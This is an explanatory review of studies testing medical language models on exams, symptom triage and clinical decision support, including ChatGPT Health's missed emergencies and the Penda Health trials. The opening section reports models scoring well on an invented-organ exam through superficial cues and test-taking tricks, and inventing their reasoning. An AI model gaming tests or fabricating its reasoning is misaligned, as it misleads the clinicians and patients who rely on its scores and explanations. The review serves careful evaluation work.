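In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) wrote an exam about an invented organ, the Glianorex, so that no real medical knowledge could help. They used language models to generate textbooks about the organ, and then generated multiple-choice questions in English and French. Models averaged 64% without being given any worked examples, while physicians scored 27%.

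The physicians' score is a useful control because it suggests that medically trained readers could not infer the answers from the questions alone, so the models must have picked up something the physicians missed. The researchers examined how the models chose their answers and found that they often relied on superficial cues and test-taking strategies, and that they also invented reasoning.

The Glianorex result shows that a model can score highly without knowing the subject, but not how much of a MedQA score comes from the same tricks. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions, so the correct answers may have had a recognisable style that human examiners' answers lack. Models trained on similar text would be likely to notice it. The experiment would have been more informative about real exams if people had written the questions.

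MetaMedQA includes 162 questions for which the correct answer is "I don't know or cannot answer." Of these, 100 are about an imaginary organ, and some of the others are malformed. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that GPT-6 Sol, a 2026 model that scored over 94% on ordinary questions, chose that answer for only 8.6% of the 162.

### Removing or swapping the image

Many medical questions come with a scan or a photograph. A test can use these questions to check *visual grounding*, which is whether an answer depends on what the image shows rather than on what such images usually show. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using questions from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA.

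Removing the image lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. GPT-4o's score fell much further on NEJM, from 66.9% to 37.3%, but by only one point on JAMA. A small drop may mean that the written description was enough to answer, so the researchers picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. The researchers then altered the options as well, and GPT-5 scored as follows.

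| Options | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| In a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 did much better than chance with the original wrong options, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers replaced them. It was therefore getting clues from the set of options. Examiners choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the options can hint at the topic even when the question asks only for the diagnosis. GPT-5 may also have seen the same sets of options in training, since many of these questions are online.

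The order of the options mattered less. When they were shuffled, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image, but its score rose slightly with the image. The drop is weak evidence of brittleness, and the results don't show any brittleness when the system is used as intended, with the image.

Guessing well is not a fault in itself. The prompt told the models to reply only with an option, and a doctor given the same instruction would guess too. GPT-4o often refused to answer without the image, which was a better response than its 3.4% score suggests. The results reflect worse on the benchmark than on the models, because it counts a correct answer as evidence of reading the image even though the model may not have needed the image.

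In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched one of the wrong options, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that had learned to connect the question with its published answer would fail in this way. But the new images may also have been harder to read, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-5 still got about half of the altered questions right, far more than it could have by ignoring the image or guessing, so its answers depended partly on the image.

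### Hiding the question or the options

Cocchieri and colleagues went further and hid the whole question, including the description of the patient. Given only the four options, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B typically still answered correctly 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

One explanation is that the models had memorised the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by showing models only the answer options and asking them to write the missing question. Another model judged whether it matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%. A success does not prove memorisation, because a model can infer a good deal about the question from four related drugs or diseases.

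If the high scores came from memory, the models should do badly on questions they could not reconstruct. On average, they scored only 7.4 percentage points lower on those questions than on the ones they could reconstruct. A model may fail to reconstruct a question that was in its training data, and the questions it can reconstruct may be easier. Still, the small gap is decent evidence that recalling particular questions accounts for a small part of the scores.

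The reverse test keeps the question and hides the options, which prevents a model from recognising the answer in a list. When Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models this way, the average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model scored lower, and the largest drops were 40.0 points for MedGemma 4B and 37.6 points for MedGemma 27B, the two models that Google had trained specially for medicine.

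Lucky guesses could account for around 12 of the 31 points in that drop. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which is about 63% when *k* is 50.9%. The other 19 points may arise because the options contain cues, or because they help a model retrieve information it did not produce unprompted, as they do for people. Some exam questions also make little sense without their options, such as those that ask which of several statements is false.

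*ReMedQA* suggests that this last problem is important. It removed questions that could not be made open-ended, rewrote the final sentence of the others, and used a second check to accept valid answers that matched none of the original options. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B then got 83% to 86% right without options, a few points below their scores on the standard questions. The two studies used different models and questions, but such a small loss after careful rewriting makes it hard to attribute most of the other study's 31-point loss to missing medical knowledge.

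Results also vary with the type of case. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 79.7% on a public set of skin cases with answer options and 44.3% without them. On a private set, GPT-5-mini scored 100% with options and 84.8% without them.

Cocchieri and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which counts a question only if the model gets all seven versions right. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the versions but only 58.0% on the strict score. The strict score can't be higher than the score on the hardest version, and GPT-5-mini got 64% when "none" was the right answer, so most of the shortfall comes from that one alteration rather than from general unreliability. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at a low reasoning setting to save money, so both might do better with more time to reason.

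### Planted details and different wording

Exam questions usually contain only relevant, accurate information, but a real patient record can include distractions and mistakes. Researchers can add these to exam questions to test whether a model gives too much weight to details just because the text mentions them.

Distracting sentences affected some earlier models much more than others. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) summarises a study in which adding them to clinical questions lowered performance by 20% for Llama 2 and 38% for Mistral, two small open models, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. *ROUNDS* tested a more persuasive addition, a wrong diagnosis from either a layperson or a clinician. GPT-5-mini's final accuracy then ranged from 37% to 85%, depending on the set of cases and who gave the advice. Some movement towards a clinician's opinion is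 reasonable, since clinicians are usually worth listening to, but it becomes a failure when the evidence in the case clearly supports a different diagnosis. The right comparison would be with doctors given the same bad advice.

Rewording should be a purer test, because the facts stay the same. Alkaeed changed the vocabulary and sentence structure of MedMCQA questions for older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The models mostly coped with synonyms but often changed their answers when the sentence structure changed. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but switched to pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) when the sentence order changed. However, software chose the replacement words by similarity, which could change a question's meaning. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". A different answer doesn't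 show that a model is brittle if the question's meaning has changed.

In a more careful test, wording barely affected the newest models' accuracy. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, rewrote 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in six styles, including very polite, anxious, poorly educated and dialectal. Every version of a case had to contain the same checklist of medical facts. The models received the patient's complaint and history and had to name a diagnosis without any options to choose from. Across the six styles in Chinese, accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 97.5% to 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and from 96.7% to 97.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Accuracy was similarly steady in English.

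The figures for two weaker models, GPT-6.2 Sol and Qwen4-Max, also moved by less than 3 points, but the margin of error in some styles allowed for a change of almost 5. The cases covered 35 common conditions, so the result may not extend to rare diseases.

Xia also found two ways a study can overstate a model's sensitivity to wording. The first is to count how many key medical terms reappear in the answer, which is a common scoring method. Scores on that measure fell by 6.85 percentage points with the new styles, but only because the models repeated the patient's words instead of the medical terms. The second is to overlook random variation. Given the same text three times, GPT-6.2 Astra named the same leading diagnosis in 95.1% of cases, while the small model MedGemma 1.5 4B did so in just 17.8%. A researcher who ran MedGemma once on each version would see many changed answers and could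 easily blame the wording.

Xia's models received all the facts at once. In a live conversation, how a patient describes a symptom can also affect which questions the system asks next, and therefore which facts it receives.

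## What happens when patients ask a chatbot how urgent their symptoms are?

An exam question gives the model the relevant facts, but a patient at home has to decide which facts to type, make sense of the reply, and choose between calling an ambulance, seeing a doctor and waiting. Doctors and nurses call sorting patients by urgency *triage*. *Under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires, and *over-triage* means advising more urgent care than necessary.

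### People with and without a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they had fallen ill at home. Three doctors wrote ten vignettes (short written patient cases) and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each case. Participants had to choose a step on the scale and name the conditions behind their choice.

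The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth group, the control, used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the vignettes, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

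Some of the loss occurred because the models named a relevant condition less often in conversations with people than when they had the full text. The rate fell from 94.7% to 65.7% for GPT-4o, from 99.2% to 67.0% for Llama 3, and from 90.8% to 73.2% for Command R+. The rest occurred because roughly half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their final answer.

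The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what people had left out. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the person never added more symptoms. One participant given the gallstones vignette did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two people using GPT-4o worked from the same vignette about bleeding around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue, but the other symptoms were already alarming, so to be safe GPT-4o should have asked how the headache began before suggesting rest.

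The chatbots also gave people little help in choosing between possible conditions. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People's final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

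The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably overstates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. A model that lists many possibilities therefore has an advantage over a person who lists one or two. Choosing a course of action is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. The gap there was much smaller, at about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance.

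The participants were also not ill. A real patient can answer a question about pain by noticing how it feels, while a participant could only reread the vignette. But real patients may be frightened, or may not know which of their symptoms matter.

Still, the random assignment makes this good evidence that a capable model does not automatically help the person using it. Exam scores would have been a poor guide to how well users did. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in some cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20% on the matching vignette. Language models playing the part of patients also did better than the real participants. Yet people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes.

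All three models date from 2024. A newer and much larger trial suggests that a better interview can reduce the first of the two losses. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States to one of five versions of a symptom checker. Some versions had instructions to ask follow-up questions, and in another the user led the conversation. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, report that the versions that questioned people systematically before suggesting a diagnosis were more accurate than both the user-led version and clinicians who worked from the same conversations. The trial measured the accuracy of the system's diagnoses but, unlike the British study, did not measure whether people then chose the right care.

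### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch, for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added test results and examination findings. Three doctors then used published guidelines to assign each of the 60 vignettes a level of urgency:

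- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Half of the vignettes had one correct level. For the other half, the edge cases, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The researchers entered each vignette 16 times, for a total of 960 answers. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance or transport.

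In the result that made the news, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, which Healthcare Brew (2026) rounded to 52%. That is 33 of 64 answers, all based on just four vignettes about two illnesses. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved asthma attacks and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health chose level C in all 33.

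ChatGPT Health's explanations often identified the danger. One of the asthma patients had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and had low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide levels. ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the ketoacidosis case, it named the illness correctly but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

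The 64 answers are less informative than answers about 64 different patients would be. As a reviewer noted in the study's published peer review file, the variations in race, gender and so on mostly made no difference, so 16 answers to one vignette are closer to 16 repeats than to 16 patients. After another comment about the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those tests. Pooling the two sets would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because the rate depends so heavily on which illnesses the researchers chose.

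ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in 64.8% of its answers about people who could safely have stayed at home. The rate was 95.3% when the vignette contained no test results. That second figure may be closer to ordinary use, since few people have laboratory results when they feel unwell.

In edge cases, ChatGPT Health moved away from its usual answer 13.3% of the time when a relative had played the symptoms down, compared with 3.3% when nobody had. But only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and only three of the 480 answers to edge cases fell below the lowest level of urgency that the doctors accepted. In cases with one correct answer, playing the symptoms down had no statistically significant effect on under-triage. These results are evidence that a relative's opinion can sway the chatbot when the decision is close, but not that it stops the chatbot from recognising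 a clear emergency.

The study also tested a safety feature, a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The banner appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about such thoughts. It should have appeared more often when the patient had mentioned a method, which signals a more serious risk, but it appeared in 16 of 96 of those answers (17%) and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not mentioned one. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a statement from the researchers' own institution, the senior author called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but a difference of three points is too small to count as a reversal.

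### OpenAI's objection and the researchers' defence

Medical Economics reported that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company said the product is built for conversations in which the patient answers follow-up questions, while the study scored a single reply to a single message. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns* adds that OpenAI continuously updates the model, so results from January may no longer hold.

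Reviewers had raised much the same objection before publication. The researchers replied that they needed a fixed format to isolate the effects of race, gender and relatives' comments, and they added the forced single-letter choice to the study's stated limitations. They also argued that the chatbot would probably do worse in real use, because their vignettes were complete and well organised while real patients leave things out.

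OpenAI's point about follow-up questions is reasonable but is not evidence that the conversations end well. The British participants could also write as many messages as they liked, but chose no better than people with a search engine.

### How the answer format changes the result

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the 51.6% came from the way the original researchers asked the question. The original prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose one letter from A to D and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

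Their first study tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 17 new cases. The models chose the right level 63.6% of the time under exam-style restrictions and 70.1% of the time when they could answer ordinary patient messages freely. For three of the models, the format made a large difference on one asthma case. When forced to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time when they could answer in their own words. The two Claude models recommended it every time in either format.

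The second study used the original 60 vignettes and six models, and it gave almost the opposite result. The researchers tested the original wording and a version rewritten in a patient's voice with the same medical facts, each with both letter and free-text answers. The last column covers only the four vignettes behind the 51.6% figure.

| Wording | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
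|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original restrictions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The answers behind the 50% figure were not very dangerous, although the figure appears to confirm the original headline. Every under-triage rating was a C. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the models typically wrote that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. Two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter according to its main recommendation, and they often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours".

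Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons why free text helped in the first study and hurt in the second:

- The cases were different. Language models had written the first set under a doctor's direction, and some of its emergencies were more obvious. Its ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, while the original patient had early, milder symptoms.
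- The first study changed several things together. Its ordinary messages came without the standing instructions that the exam-style prompts had, and some also left out measurements. The second study changed the wording and the answer format separately.
- Converting free text into a letter loses information. In the second study, the same patient messages scored 84.4% when the model chose the letter and 78.7% when other models had to infer it.

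They consider the last reason the most important. It can't be the whole explanation, because language models also converted the free-text answers in the first study. The cases probably matter just as much. In the first study's asthma case the models told the patient plainly to get emergency care, so the conversion had nothing to lose. The original vignettes drew more conditional advice, which does not fit on a four-letter scale. (A related study of the internal activity of smaller models, using the same vignettes, also traced the effect of format to the point where the model picks a letter.)

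An earlier version of the paper claimed that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. The October 2026 version withdrew that claim in its general form. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the study design cannot distinguish a change in their advice from a change in how the researchers scored it.

The reply weakens the 51.6% figure more than it weakens the case against ChatGPT Health. Given the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department in all 12 attempts, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. For ketoacidosis with test results, the models were right in all 12 attempts and ChatGPT Health in 11 of 16. The prompts had the same format, so format alone cannot explain the difference. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, which is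 one possible cause. The comparison is not exact, because the reply used only one of the 16 versions of each vignette.

Doctors also disagree about the right answer. In a news report reproduced in Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, Ramaswamy said anyone with medical training would send such a patient to the emergency department. The doctor who co-wrote the reply and checked a sample of answers for it did not think the asthma patients needed to go there immediately. The original rating has stronger support, since three doctors reached it independently using guidelines, but 28 of the 33 errors depend on that judgment about asthma.

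The reply also partly supports OpenAI's point about conversation. By an automated count of key phrases, 60% of the free-text answers made urgent care conditional on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a question for the patient. A test that stops after one message cannot show what the model would have advised once the patient replied. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which researchers write the patient's answers to the model's questions in advance.

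### Facts the patient never mentions

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that the most dangerous errors come from what the patient does not say. In their invented example, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that it started while she was lifting a suitcase, that it peaked within seconds, or that it is the most painful headache she has ever had. Those details point to bleeding around the brain. The chatbot does not misread her message, but it gives dangerous advice because it recommends a routine appointment without asking about them.

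They argue that a clinician who has heard very little becomes more careful, considering more possible illnesses, ordering tests more readily and asking questions before deciding. They also argue that neither pretraining nor later training on people's preferences teaches a language model that a missed emergency is far worse than an unnecessary scan.

Their main evidence comes from *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026). Auger and Scott, neurologists at Imperial College London, created 1,000 simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient with a headache or facial pain. The conversations covered 33 diagnoses in equal numbers. Auger and Scott varied how talkative, anxious or medically knowledgeable the patient was, and how much of the medical history each conversation contained, from 20% to 100%. GPT-5.2 and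 GPT-5-mini then read the conversations and answered questions about diagnosis, tests, treatment and urgency.

With a complete history, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time. With less information it did not become noticeably more careful:

| GPT-5.2 | Complete history | 20% of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of diagnoses it listed | 5.28 | 5.27 |
| Said it could not yet decide about a test | 5.2% | 13.8% |
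| Advised routine follow-up or self-care in an emergency | 7.0% | 42.9% |

GPT-5-mini's rate of unsafe advice in emergencies rose from 9.3% to 54.8%. When the conversations contained at most 40% of the history, both models also advised against a lumbar puncture (a test of the fluid around the spine) in every relevant case of bleeding around the brain. These included cases where the models had listed such bleeding as a possible diagnosis.

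The results are worrying, but the test made it hard for the models to be cautious. They read finished transcripts and could not ask questions. When asked about tests such as scans, they could answer that it was inappropriate to decide, but for urgency they had to choose one of four levels. Every transcript also ended by stating that the patient's neurological examination was normal, a reassuring finding that nobody typing at home would have. Each level of transcript completeness included only about 42 emergencies, so the true rate behind the 42.9% could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 57%. No doctors read the same incomplete transcripts, so the claim that they would have been more careful is plausible but untested here.

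Other findings suggest that training does not prevent language models from asking questions. More than a third of the free-text answers in the reply to the ChatGPT Health study contained a question, and instructions to interview the patient improved accuracy in the Fitbit trial. Sivanathan and colleagues accept that developers can make models ask questions, but warn that the models may not ask them well. They cite an experiment in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%.

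Eight of the paper's 13 authors list an affiliation with Atman Labs, an AI company, yet the paper declares no conflict of interest and no institutional interest in its subject. Taffin's company profile, *Atman Labs*, quotes the firm as believing that "standalone AI technologies" cannot match human intelligence, which it describes as a combination of deep knowledge and proactive interaction. Such a company could benefit from the argument that ordinary language models do not ask enough questions. The tie does not make the argument wrong, and Auger and Scott, who produced the headache data, declare no competing interests. But the paper's declarations should have included the tie.

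### Why the likeliest diagnosis is the wrong guide

The part of the argument about unequal costs does not depend on how language models work. Suppose that missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the emergency department, and let *p* be the probability that the patient has an emergency. Telling the patient to stay at home has an expected cost of 100*p*. Sending the patient to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, because the trip is unnecessary only if there is no emergency. Hospital is the better advice when

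100*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/101, or about 1%.

A patient's headache might be 90% likely to be from tension, 8% likely to be a migraine and 2% likely to be a bleed around the brain. The patient should go to hospital, because staying at home has an expected harm of 2 and going has an expected harm of 0.98. A system that acted on the most likely diagnosis would recommend rest.

If a missed emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1/(1 + *R*), which is about 9% for a ratio of 10 and 0.1% for a ratio of 1,000. The ratio of 100 is only an illustration, and the right one varies with the illness and with how crowded the hospital is. Vafa and colleagues used the same arithmetic to reach a 99% confidence threshold for high-stakes questions. At a ratio of 100, a chatbot should tell someone to stay at home only if it is at least 99% confident that they can.

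The same method shows how much a good question helps. Suppose 10,000 people have headaches and 50 of them (0.5%) have a bleed. That is below the threshold, so without more information the best single rule is to send everyone home. Suppose the chatbot then asks whether the headache reached its worst within seconds, and 90% of the people with a bleed say yes, as do 10% of the others. These figures are invented, but they show how the consequences compare.

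| Advice | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary visits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays at home | 50 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Everyone goes to hospital | 0 | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| Ask, and send those who say yes | 5 | 995 | 1,495 |

The probability of a bleed rises to about 4% among people who say yes, well above the threshold, and falls to less than 0.1% among those who say no. Asking this one question cuts the total cost by 70%, even though a tension headache or migraine is still the more likely explanation for almost everyone.

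The fact that some errors do more harm than others does not explain every failure, however. ChatGPT Health had already identified ketoacidosis when it advised waiting, so a rule about unlikely illnesses would not have helped. It misjudged how quickly the illness needed treatment. Language models can also err towards caution. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies, but chose the right level of urgency in only 42% to 46% of all 112 cases because they recommended overly urgent care for many of the milder ones.

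Erring towards escalation is safer for the individual patient, but it leads to unnecessary hospital visits. Among patients whose risk of an emergency is just above 1%, a system that sends everyone to hospital causes about 100 unnecessary visits for each emergency it catches. Sivanathan and colleagues point to crowded emergency departments, chains of further tests and staff who stop taking alarms seriously, and they want evaluations to penalise needless escalation as well as missed emergencies.

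## What happens when clinicians work with these systems?

A clinician who uses a language system can examine the patient, ask more questions and reject bad advice, so hospitals and developers often count on clinicians to catch the system's mistakes. This works only if clinicians accept good advice more often than bad, and researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and the United States have tested whether they do.

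### AI Consult before the trial

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. A clinical officer could press a button to send a patient's notes to GPT-4o, with identifying details removed, and get comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

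Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, asked physicians to review 1,469 uses of this first version. The physicians had safety concerns about 37% of the notes that clinical officers had written before asking for advice. They judged that 99% of GPT-4o's responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines, but that 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation.

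Clinical officers adopted 67 of those 115 recommendations (58%) at least in part but, by the researchers' count, acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers defined harmful advice rather than from poor judgment. They rechecked the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes. A clinical officer counts as adopting such advice by changing nothing, whereas acting on a helpful suggestion takes extra work.

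Penda's own audit of 100 earlier responses had found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards, so any figure for harmful advice depends heavily on who is judging.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background and checks the notes whenever the clinical officer finishes a section. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and, for a serious one, a red pop-up that the clinical officer must acknowledge. Penda gave this version to half of its clinicians, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. Physicians who read notes from the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer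 treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

All but one of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. A more basic problem is that the physicians judged care from the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. If a clinical officer asks how long a cough has lasted but doesn't write down the answer, a reminder to record it would make the visit look better on paper without changing the care. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

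### The randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

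Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, so the unadjusted odds ratio is (102/4,591) ÷ (94/4,560), or 1.08. Yet the trial's main result was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool.

The likely explanation is that the adjusted figure accounts for which clinic each patient attended. The researchers randomized clinicians, not patients, and the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the group with more patients at those clinics will look worse, and this can reverse a result.

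| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool lowers the odds of failure by about a quarter at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients in the tool group attended clinic A. The trial's statistical model also allowed for differences between individual clinicians, so having a few clinicians with many failures would affect the adjusted figure less than it would the raw rates.

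The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately.

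NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures but noted that it was not statistically significant. The 23% is a reduction in the adjusted odds, but the number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

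As in the earlier study, physicians rated the notes higher when clinicians had the tool, but the trial found no clear improvement in prescribing or in the management of high blood pressure. The trial also found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, although it was too small to rule out rare harms.

A tool can help one patient a great deal without changing the average outcome. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A trial that counts treatment failures over 14 days could easily miss such a benefit.

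### How clinicians responded to the most serious alerts

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 responses that had triggered a red alert. They rated 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of those decisions unjustified.

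Most of the 716 decisions that the physicians judged unjustified did not come from clinicians obeying the system without thinking. Only 82 of the 1,000 responses were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice that the physicians considered safe. Clinical officers followed advice fully only 195 times, so in at least 439 of those decisions they had followed safe advice only partly or not at all.

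The physicians may have been too harsh because they were working from records. A clinical officer might have had a good reason that was not in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

### A second examination in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reduced this dependence on notes by having a physician examine the same patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered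 them.

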